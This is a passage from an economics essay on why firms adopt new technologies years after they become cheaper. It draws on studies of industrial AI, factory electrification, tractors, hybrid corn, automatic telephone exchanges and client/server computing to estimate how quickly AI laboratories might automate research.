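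Tewari, a venture investor, offers a model without data on real adoption decisions, and he leaves out competition. Competition matters for AI laboratories because a firm that waits while a rival moves ahead may permanently lose customers, which lowers the value of waiting.

### Skills and procedures that the accounts leave out

Electric motors let factories arrange production more flexibly, but only if they changed their layout. Much complementary investment of this kind doesn't appear as investment in a firm's accounts, because they record the wages of the people who do the work but not the better procedures that result.

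Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a year. One year, ten of them stop making chairs to learn how to use new machines. The workshop makes 90 chairs, so output per worker falls by 10%, but this figure leaves out the skills and procedures the workshop has developed. Later, the 100 workers make 115 chairs a year. Output per worker is now 15% higher than at the start, and part of that gain is the return on the uncounted investment.

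*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) turned this into a model of whole economies. Official statistics understate productivity growth while firms are building up skills and procedures, then overstate it once firms benefit from them. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J. After counting the unrecorded investment that went with computers and software in the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital that go into it) was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

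In the pure form of this account, the dip is a measurement error and the firm loses nothing, but it still has to pay the wages during the dip and wait for the return. This delays adoption when the new method needs a lot of such investment and the firm cannot easily carry the cost. A firm short of cash may put off adoption, and so may a manager whose bonus depends on this year's output.

### What happened to firms that adopted AI

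The productivity dip among American manufacturers seems to be real, not just a matter of bookkeeping. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses about their use of AI, such as software that predicts machine failures. Plants that used more AI were less productive. One standard deviation more AI use (a measure of how much use varies across plants) was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

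That comparison could mislead if struggling plants were more likely to try AI, so McElheran and colleagues also used differences in whether a lack of AI skills had held plants back. This gave a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose decision depended on having those skills, and the researchers do not treat it as typical. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The disruption was also visible inside the plants. Those that used AI had more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked, such as setting clear production targets and reviewing problems regularly. Young plants lost less, which is mildly good news for AI laboratories, since they are also young.

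The gains came later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. In firms of all ages it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in the whole sector shrank by 1.5%. Both figures cover only the plants and firms that survived, so they overstate the benefits of adoption. McElheran and colleagues did not know what year each plant had adopted AI, so they could not say how long the dip lasts, which a forecaster would need to know. Few plants had gone through the dip. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% used any AI in 2021. The plants' most common reasons for not using it were cost and the lack of a suitable use.

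These plants adopted AI before ChatGPT. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) also covers later years, using 13,331 listed firms around the world. Rice and Guerrini had a language model search earnings-call transcripts for signs that a company was really using AI, and paired 1,296 adopters with similar firms that were not. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than their counterparts'. Afterward it grew about 1.6 points faster, although the evidence for the gain is weak, and the adopters' employment grew more slowly.

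Generative AI may need less reorganization than older kinds of AI, which would make the dip shorter. Firms that adopted AI around 2020 may also have reached the upward part of the curve by then. Rice and Guerrini's later figures cannot settle the question because they mix those firms with new adopters. Talking about AI on an earnings call is also an imperfect sign of using it.

Firms still report much smaller gains from AI than studies find on single tasks. Rice and Guerrini cite field experiments in which AI raised output in customer support by 15% and the number of coding tasks completed by 26%. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, chief financial officers reported an average labor productivity gain from AI of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% for 2026. AI News (2026) reported that over 90% of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries saw no effect of AI on their headcount in the past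 three years. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that the gap between task-level and firm-level gains reflects slow organizational change and complementary investment, and that many firms also restrict the use of AI or lack the training for it.

### Would "true" cost parity still set the date?

A defender of the parity argument can reply that these are all ordinary costs, including the reorganization, the lost output and the year of using a machine that will soon be out of date. On this view, sensible firms will switch once the price of AI plus these costs falls to the cost of people, so "true" parity would set the date after all.

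Much of this is right. The four mechanisms can delay even firms that are rational and unafraid of change, and a firm that waits for a better version is not forgoing a net gain. A forecaster who could count every cost and benefit could make a good prediction of when the firm will switch by finding the point where they balance.

But that point no longer depends mainly on AI. For the earlier example of a firm whose old method costs 100 a year, the table gives the highest yearly cost of the new method at which the firm should switch immediately.

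| Cost of each switch | Firm expects no better version | Firm expects a version at 60 next year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| 150 | 85 | 62 |

The new method's current cost of 80 is not enough to predict whether the firm will switch. If switching is cheap, the firm will switch whatever it expects for next year, but if switching is expensive, its decision depends on those expectations. A rumor about next year's version could then change the decision even if today's price stays the same. True parity comes close to the point where the new method becomes cheaper than the old one only when switching is almost free.

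Lower prices alone may have a limited effect on automation, based on estimates by Svanberg and colleagues. Even if data and computing were free and each system needed only a small engineering team, the vision tasks worth automating would account for only 49% of the pay for such tasks. If prices stayed the same but a single system could serve the whole economy, the share would be 88%. If the cost of vision systems halved every year from 2022, half of the tasks would be worth automating by 2026, but a few would still not be worth it in 2042.

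Firms also reach true parity at different times. A large industrial bakery could reach it decades before a bakery with five bakers, although both would buy the same system. A forecaster who gives a single year for true parity has to specify which firms it applies to. This is less of a problem for AI research, which few firms do, but two laboratories with the same model could still reach true parity years apart if one had to rebuild more of its procedures.

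The faster prices fall, the sooner a new method becomes cheaper than the old one. But a firm that expects prices to keep falling also has a reason to wait if switching is expensive. A forecaster who assumes faster progress may therefore need to assume a longer delay after the new method becomes cheaper.

A forecaster can use true parity only if its parts can be measured before firms switch. If the only evidence of a high reorganization cost is that firms haven't switched yet, the claim that firms switch at true parity can never be wrong, and it can't give a date. A forecast would need separate estimates of what a reorganization costs, how much work it would cover, what managers expect from the next version and what benefits the switch would bring. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a vision system's work was worth twice as much as a person's, the share worth automating rose only from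 23% to 30%. A laboratory that values speed highly could still reach true parity before agents are cheaper than people.

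## Electric power in factories, 1880 to 1930

The best-known case of a long delay is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo & the Computer*. Computers had by then spread through American business without any visible effect on productivity, and David argued that electricity had been just as slow. Practical electric light and power dated from about 1880, but motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. People who cite a forty-year lag usually mean this gap. Because it starts from the invention, it includes all the years in which electricity still cost more than steam. A forecaster estimating how long firms wait after cost parity has to exclude those years.

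### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A factory in 1880 typically ran on one large steam engine or water wheel. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineering journals of the period to reconstruct how the power reached the machines. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these shafts to shorter ones, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to carry power to the floors above.

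Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts regardless of the order of the work, so workers carried half-finished goods back and forth. The holes for the belts let fire spread between floors. All the shafting turned all day even if only one machine was working, and friction took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a main shaft or the engine broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

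Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, and for some years they put a motor where the engine had been. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, placed its motors in the basement beside the old engines and belted them to the existing shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the building, the flow of materials and the stoppages did not change. At least one shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

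In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. A foreman could shut down one group while the others ran, and a broken shaft stopped only one workshop. Factories could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built one with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive with belts from a single line of shafting.

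The last step was one motor per machine, which engineers called unit drive. Factories could now arrange machines in the order of the work. With the shafts gone, there was room overhead for cranes and better lighting, and a failed motor stopped only its own machine. Roofs and walls no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so owners could put up lighter, single-story buildings. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials accounted for over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout could save a good deal of labor.

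Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. A motor that drove a group only had to meet the group's average demand, since the machines rarely all worked hard at once. Engineers argued about which system was better from the 1890s into the 1920s, and unit drive became the usual choice only after the First World War.

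### How fast motors spread

In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine also compiled figures for the capacity of the equipment that drove factory machinery. In these figures, "direct drive" means engines and water wheels connected to the machines by shafts and belts.

| Year | Direct drive (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Electric share |
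|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.02 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1909 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 25% |
| 1919 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 53% |
| 1929 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 78% |

Electric motors' share of factory power capacity passed half in about 1918. Later shares somewhat overstate the work motors did, because a factory that moved from group to unit drive multiplied its motor capacity without using more power.

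Productivity jumped when the spread of motors was nearly complete. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1%. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital, which had halved between 1879 and 1919, rose by about half in the 1920s. Still, growth-accounting studies that Damron cites, including one by David, attribute only a quarter to a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

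### When electricity became cheaper than steam

The date when electricity reached cost parity with steam depended on how much power a factory used. A steam engine of five to ten horsepower burned seven to ten pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5. In January 1891 the engineer Louis Bell told an audience in Philadelphia that electric power commonly cost $6 per horsepower per month. At that price, five horsepower cost about as much per day as the wages of the man who would otherwise have tended a small steam engine. A small workshop near a power station had therefore already reached parity.

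But prices varied a good deal. Bell's figure works out to just under 2 cents per horsepower-hour, while an 1888 magazine article, quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electrification Perspectives* (2017), gave 8 to 10 cents as the usual upper limit.

Large factories in 1891 still did better with their own steam engines unless they could get cheap hydroelectric power. Over the next two decades, many of them used steam to generate electricity for their own motors. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity made on site. David and Wright report that electricity rates fell substantially in real terms from 1914 to 1917. Buying power from a utility became attractive to factories in general only after that. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on purchased power.

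The lag to the halfway mark in 1918 changes greatly with the starting point.

| Starting point | Year | Years until motors reached half of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Practical electric light and power | about 1880 | 38 |
| First motor in a factory | 1883 | 35 |
| Electricity cheaper for small users near a power station | 1891 | 27 |
| Utility rates fall for factories in general | 1914–1917 | 1 to 4 |

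For a typical factory buying new equipment, electric and direct drive probably cost about the same around 1905. The date of 1891 is too early for any plant that needed hundreds of horsepower, and 1914 to 1917 is too late for the many plants that already ran motors on their own electricity. From 1899 to 1909, factories added almost as much electric capacity as direct drive (4.1 million against 4.6 million horsepower), and after 1909 all the net growth was electric. Because the 1905 date is a guess based on what firms bought, it cannot be used to test whether firms buy at parity.

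If electricity reached cost parity in 1905, 25 of the 38 years from 1880 to 1918 came before parity and 13 came after. If it reached parity between 1914 and 1917, 34 to 37 of those years came before. So for a typical factory, at least two-thirds of the often-cited forty years, and perhaps nearly all of them, passed before electricity was the cheaper source of power.

### Why the price of power mattered so little

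That answer treats electricity purely as a replacement for steam. But energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's output, and Devine puts the whole cost of driving the machines at probably about 5%.

Suppose a factory spends $100 to make 100 units, with $50 going to materials, $5 to driving the machines and $45 to everything else. If motors on the old shafts cut the cost of driving the machines by a quarter, each unit costs 98.75 cents instead of a dollar. If unit drive instead doubles the cost of driving the machines, but the better layout lets the same people and machines make 120 units, the factory spends $60 on materials, $10 on driving the machines and $45 on everything else. The total is $115, or about 96 cents per unit. Unit drive saves over three times as much per unit as motors on the old shafts, although driving the machines costs 8.3 cents per unit instead of the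 original 5.

Manufacturers noticed at the time that electric drive did more than save power. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed it even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If those gains were typical, many factories could have profited from unit drive about twenty years before it became common, whatever their utility charged.

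The gains in Crocker's reports were probably not typical, because the reports came from engineers and from firms that were pleased with the result. Damron, who followed cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, measured a smaller gain. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by 10% and their total factor productivity by 9%, relative to mills that did not. Damron compared each mill with itself over time, so a mill that was always well run does not distort the result, although one that hired a better manager in the year it electrified still could. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were much more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. A 10% gain is still several times what a factory could save on energy, so something other than the price of power must explain a good part of the delay in adopting the new layout.

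### Old plants, scarce expertise and new utilities

Only one of the three parts of David's explanation, the growth of the utilities, concerns the wait for parity. Cheap purchased power required steam turbines, which power companies began to install around 1900, and networks large enough to keep them in heavy use. It also required state regulation, which largely freed the utilities from the control of town governments. Investors then put money into regional networks. Britain, where small local suppliers were common, built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones, which suggests that manufacturers moved quickly once they had both cheap power and a proven way of using it.

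The other two causes applied after parity. Many factories built for steam were still serviceable, and replacing them did not pay. The horsepower figures fit this well. Direct-drive capacity hardly changed between 1909 and 1919, so factories were adding motors without retiring many engines. That capacity fell by a third in the 1920s, when firms invested heavily in new plants. David and Wright suspect that the First World War delayed some of this investment, since unit drive spread more smoothly in Japan.

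The new layout also needed architects and engineers who had worked out its details for many kinds of factory. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. Toolmakers had to learn too. In 1901 they generally did not build machines that could be connected directly to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. The Detroit Edison Company tried to shorten the delay in 1905 by lending manufacturers motors and doing the engineering work free of charge.

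### Was reorganization really so slow?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute that these barriers were high. They used census tables for industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that had always used a lot of power with those that had used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and far from them. By 1900, productivity within 70 kilometers of a plant was already growing faster in the power-intensive industries. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries also used more capital per worker, employed people in a wider variety of occupations, and had fewer medium-skilled craftsmen.

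When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long lag. They conclude that electricity may have spread slowly across the country because it offered most early users little net benefit, and that factories with cheap power adapted fast. This supports the view that factories spent most of the forty years waiting for electricity to reach cost parity.

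The census tables are weaker evidence that old factories were easy to convert, because they give totals for each industry in a city and don't distinguish new electric factories from converted steam factories. Damron could follow individual plants. Outside textiles, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than others, but the gain was smaller when Damron tracked the same factories from 1915 to 1920. Some of the advantage evidently belonged to factories that had started out electric.

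### Higher wages after the First World War

David and Wright also point to more expensive labor, a cause that had little to do with electricity. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this supply, and laws passed in the early 1920s kept it low. After 1920 an hour of industrial labor cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. This made layouts that reduced carrying and fetching more valuable to factory owners. Employers also hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited electrified plants because one careless worker could disrupt a continuous flow of materials.

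Rising labor costs were not enough by themselves to produce rapid productivity growth. Real labor costs per unit of output rose about as fast in British manufacturing as in American between 1913 and 1924, at roughly 4.5% a year. But British total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 5.3% in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright think American firms responded more strongly because they had long experience of high wages and could hire more high school graduates, who learned new routines quickly. Britain also got cheap power later, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wages from that of electricity.

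### Which factories moved first

Printers and makers of clothing and textiles were among the first to use electric motors, because they needed clean rooms and steady speeds. Printing and publishing had over a quarter of all factory motor capacity in 1889. One Boston printer of banknotes ran its press rooms on a ten-horsepower motor that took up less than 18 cubic feet, while a steam engine would have taken up ten to fifteen times the space. Small firms also had reason to adopt motors early, because their alternatives were a small, inefficient engine or shaft power rented from a landlord.

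Larger factories electrified early if they were close to falling water. A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose group drive in 1893, and the country's largest nut and bolt factory did the same near Niagara Falls, where cheap hydroelectric power became available in 1895. In North Carolina, Damron found that factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electrified than those more than 70 kilometers away, but those 30 to 70 kilometers away were not.

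New and growing firms had less to scrap. Many North Carolina cotton mills were new because the industry was moving south, and the share that used electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. The Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut switched to unit drive mainly because shafts and belts got in the way of expanding its plant.

Existing factories that ran on steam electrified sooner than those that ran on water. The owner of a water-powered mill had already paid for the dam and wheel and had no coal bill to cut. Corporations also electrified sooner than partnerships and individual owners, which Damron attributes mainly to corporations' larger capital investment.

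## Tractors, telephone exchanges, seed corn and business computers

American factories took roughly 13 years after cost parity to get half of their power capacity from electric motors, but we can't tell from one case whether such a delay is normal. Tractors, hybrid seed corn, automatic telephone exchanges and networked business computers are useful comparisons because they required very different amounts of reorganization. A farmer could try hybrid corn on a few acres, but a bank had to rewrite its essential software before it could retire its central computer.

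### Tractors and the price of farm labor

Between 1920 and 1960, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 26 million to about 3 million. Tractors replaced most of them, and cars replaced some. Economic historians long thought that farmers had adopted tractors too slowly. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought tractors much faster in the later decades. Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

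Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argued that the farmers had been right to wait, for reasons other than the price of a tractor. Early tractors were poor machines, and farm labor was cheap. Their index of tractor quality, built from the features of almost every model on sale from 1919 to 1955, more than doubled over that period. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses takes more hours than working with a tractor, so higher wages favor the tractor even if nothing else changes.

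Suppose preparing a field takes $6 of horse costs and ten hours of labor, or $12 of tractor costs and four hours. At 50 cents an hour, the horses cost $11 and the tractor $14. At $1 an hour, both cost $16. A better tractor that cut tractor costs to $9 and still took four hours of labor would have reached parity at the old wage, with both methods at $11.

In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, farmers can rent any amount of horse or tractor time and choose the cheapest mix every year, with no cost of switching. The rent on a tractor covers the value it loses over the year. That loss is larger when a better model is about to appear, so the rent already reflects the advantage of waiting. Horses and tractors are good but imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of about 5.5, meaning that if horse work becomes 1% more expensive relative to tractor work, farms use about 5.5% more tractor work relative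 to horse work. If the relative cost of horse work doubles, that ratio rises about 44-fold. A steady change in relative cost therefore makes tractor adoption start slowly, speed up and then slow down again, the S-shaped curve that economists often attribute to inertia or learning.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model closely reproduces the number of tractors on farms from 1910 to 1960 when it uses the actual prices, wages and interest rates. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade. The price of horses has little effect on its predictions.

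The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri estimated the elasticity from the same history of tractors and horses that the model then reproduced, and chose its other settings to match 1910 and 1960. They also averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge in a sense stands in for the switching costs they left out. Farm employment and land prices are a fairer test, because Manuelli and Seshadri did not tune the model to follow either one over time. The correlation between model and data was 0.73 for employment and 0.67 for land prices. After 1940, farmers in the model give up their horses much faster than real farmers did, as one would expect if real farmers kept using animals they already owned.

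Even so, the paper shows that anyone who treats a 1920 tractor as the same product as a 1950 one will date cost parity to the 1920s and find a twenty-year delay, much of which never happened. A forecaster who compares the token prices of two generations of agents without considering how often each succeeds risks the same error.

### Seed corn and the size of the gain

Hybrid corn, which comes from crossing specially inbred plants, yielded about 15% to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere. Farmers could switch to it without dramatically changing how they farmed. If a cost advantage ever sets the timing of adoption, it should do so for hybrid corn.

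Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid seed corn in each state and farming district, describing each curve by when it starts, how steeply it climbs, and where it levels off. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that profit explained much of the variation in all three.

Breeders had a workable method for producing hybrid corn by 1918, but they had to develop superior seed separately for each region. Farmers in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. These dates closely tracked the years in which hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties in local trials (rank correlation 0.93). Southern farmers adopted hybrids later largely because, for most of that time, nobody was selling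 them seed worth planting. Seed companies had gone first to the places with the most corn, and southern research stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s.

After good hybrid seed went on sale, the fastest areas took about four years to go from planting it on 10% of their corn acreage to 90%, and the slowest took about twelve, by Manuelli and Seshadri's reading of Griliches's estimates. Farmers switched fastest around Iowa, where they gained the most in absolute terms. A yield increase of 15% to 20% adds 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 to 4 on an acre that yields 20. Griliches found that yield per acre and acres of corn per farm together explained much of the difference in speed.

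A bigger gain is a stronger incentive, and it is also easier to see. A farmer comparing two kinds of seed has to separate the effect of the seed from chance differences in weather and soil. In a simple comparison, doubling the true difference cuts the number of trials needed to detect it to about a quarter. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrids in the first year he tried them. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, where yields were low and erratic, hybrids stopped spreading at 30% to 60% of the acreage because they were not profitable on the rest of the land.

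Rural sociologists had explained the adoption of hybrid corn by farmers' education, income and personality. Griliches tried measures of living standards and found they did not help explain the differences between states. But he conceded that poor farmers and poor corn land went together so closely in the United States that it was very hard to separate their effects. Looking back on his work later, he named the rising yield advantage of hybrids and their falling price as major forces behind their spread. This is close to the account of tractors as an improving product.

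Hybrid corn is the best evidence that people adopt a technology when it pays. It also indicates a minimum delay, because Iowa's farmers took several years to switch even though the gain was large and visible and they had almost nothing to reorganize.

### Telephone exchanges and everything the operators did

In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The work was among the most common jobs for American women (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024). Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, had invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and redirected his calls. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, did not convert its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, until 1978.

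Those 89 years are surprising because AT&T was the largest American firm for most of the century, could raise capital easily and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives to find out what held it back.

For the first 28 years, automatic switches were not good enough. AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s showed neither worthwhile savings nor better service. Its engineers first found around 1917 that the switches could match operators on speed and errors. They recommended them for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

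Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who could not get through. AT&T had also designed its telephones, directories and prices around operators. To convert an exchange, a local company had to install the switches, sometimes in a new building, give every customer a new telephone and teach people to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T printed letters next to the digits on the dial to let them dial the start of the name.

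Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might rationally choose not to automate such a task. Suppose a unit of service costs 80 when people do all the work and the parts fit together. A machine that does only the switching saves 15 in labor but adds 20 in lost fit, because billing, telephones and customer habits no longer match it, so the cost rises to 85. Automating the connected work as well saves another 15 and restores the fit, which lowers the cost to 50. The firm therefore does nothing until it can afford to convert everything, and comparing the machine's cost with the operator's wage would not reveal this.

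To see whether the rest of the business changed, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates on which cities adopted dial, and matched them with census records from 1910 to 1940. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after dial arrived, relative to cities that had not adopted it. Employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30%. The companies employed more clerks and mechanics and replaced electricians with electrical engineers. This confirms that automating one task changed many jobs, but it does not measure how many years those changes delayed adoption. Before 1917, the poor quality of the switches would have been enough to explain the delay.

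After 1917, city size mattered most for adoption. Of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% for the rest. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so a city's operators had far more to learn than a town's and more switchboards to pass calls between. In the model, the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections, roughly the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 100 times as many subscribers as a town would save about 10,000 times as much by automating. The exact square is a simplification, but it shows how a machine could be worth buying in Chicago but not on Catalina, which had about 2,000 residents when AT&T finally converted it.

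Some small independent companies were an exception and bought Strowger's switches early for rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may have felt less pressure than a firm with rivals. But regulators limited its return on capital, which gave it a reason to invest in machinery, because a larger investment justified higher prices. State-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia took just as long to automate. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, and Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. All three were effectively monopolies, so the comparison can't show how fast competing firms, such as AI laboratories, would move.

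### Business computers and the users' own inventions

In the 1980s large organizations ran their payrolls, reservations and accounts on a mainframe, a powerful central computer that staff used through simple terminals. By the end of the decade they had an alternative, client/server computing, in which desktop computers shared the work with smaller central machines. The trade press presented it as newer, cheaper and better, and expected mainframes to disappear quickly.

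Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, using yearly surveys up to 1994. The sample covers nearly 60% of the country's users of large systems. By 1994 about 60% of the sites had bought server-class equipment, or 42% on a stricter definition, but only 15% had removed their last mainframe. Total mainframe capacity was still growing, because sites tended to build new applications on servers and leave the old ones on mainframes. About a fifth of the sites dropped out of the survey, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

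Hardware had typically been only a fifth to a quarter of a computing center's budget, so even halving its price would have cut the total by an eighth at most. Most of the difficulty was in what Bresnahan and Greenstein call co-invention, the work users have to do themselves to make a new technology useful. An airline's reservation system contains years of decisions about how the airline operates. Moving it to a new system meant rewriting the programs, redefining jobs and sometimes changing how the airline dealt with suppliers and customers. The tools were scarce at first, and programmers who knew the new systems were expensive.

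Organizations also protected themselves by running the old and new systems together until they trusted the new one. Duplicate machines and software could cost a site hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and the overlap could last many months. A laboratory would face a similar cost if it had agents and researchers do the same work until it trusted the agents, whatever the agents cost per task.

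Bresnahan and Greenstein used the differences between sites to test several explanations for the delay. One popular theory was that the most complicated sites would move first, because they were the most frustrated with their mainframes. Another was that computer departments delayed the move to protect their expertise. At sites with complex, heavily networked applications, one standard deviation more software written in-house was associated with a 10% to 15% longer expected wait for the first server. At sites with simple applications, the increase was under 3%.

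However, in-house software did not delay the removal of the last mainframe, as it should have if computer staff had been blocking the change to protect themselves. Bresnahan and Greenstein therefore lean weakly toward the view that sites with in-house software had more to rewrite. This evidence comes from the quickest sites, since only a small minority had removed their last mainframe by 1994. The computer staff also had a place in the new system once they had learned it, while researchers facing full automation might not.

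Scientists and engineers moved their calculations off large central computers much more easily, beginning in the 1970s and 1980s, because their programs needed speed and had few links to the rest of the organization.

In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) measured how long computers took to pay off by comparing changes in computer use with changes in productivity and output at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as a normal investment would, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that firms had also been making complementary investments, which took years to pay off. Random errors in measuring computers could account for part of this increase, because they distort a one-year change more than a seven-year change. But the pattern fits the mainframe study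 well and gives a rough estimate of the lag.

### Counting from parity

The table compares the four technologies with factory electrification. The parity dates are approximate, and an empty cell means that no study gives a date for the event.

| Technology | First workable version | Cheaper for a typical user | Half adoption | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 1883 | about 1905 | about 1918 | Costly power, then old buildings and layouts |
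| Tractors | by 1910 | 1940s | | Poor early machines and low farm wages |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1918 | early 1930s | about 1938 | Breeders had to develop seed for each region |
| Automatic telephone exchanges | 1889 | about 1917 in large cities | 1930s | Unreliable early switches, links to other work, small towns |
| Client/server computing | late 1980s | | 1993 for starting, after 1994 for finishing | Users had to rewrite their own software |

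The corn date is calculated from 1936, when Iowa reached the 10% mark, and the four years that the fastest areas needed. The tractor date assumes that Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation is correct.

In the cases with dates for both cost parity and half adoption, half adoption came about five years after parity for corn, 13 years after for motors, and 13 to 23 years after for telephone exchanges. So people did usually delay after parity, but for much less time than the gap between invention and adoption suggests. The delay was shortest for corn, which required the least reorganization, but this is only a pattern in a few cases. The parity dates for motors and tractors are also inferred partly from what people bought.

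Cost advantage was a better predictor of who would adopt first. Corn farmers on rich land switched to hybrid seed before those on poor land, large cities got dial service before small towns, and factories near cheap hydroelectric power were early users of electric motors. A forecaster who knew only the savings could have put the users in roughly the right order, but would not have known what year any of them would start.

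The time to half adoption also averages over many users who reach parity at different times. Frontier AI research takes place in a few companies, so the time a single organization needs to switch is more relevant, but there is less evidence on it. After its 1917 recommendation, AT&T took about twenty years to convert half its network, though it had thousands of exchanges to rebuild. Most of the mainframe sites that had started to switch by 1994 had not finished.

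### Famous delays and ordinary ones

These cases are a biased sample, because economists are more likely to write about a technology that took forty years to spread than one that took three, which leaves little to explain. Feigenbaum and Gross note that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without significant changes in medical practice, but few people cite these examples when they discuss how long automation takes. A forecaster who looks only at dynamos, tractors and switchboards will probably expect too long a delay.

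There is also a bias in the other direction, because studies of how technologies spread nearly always cover ones that did. They rarely include adoption curves for cheaper methods that nobody adopted or that better methods overtook partway through their spread.

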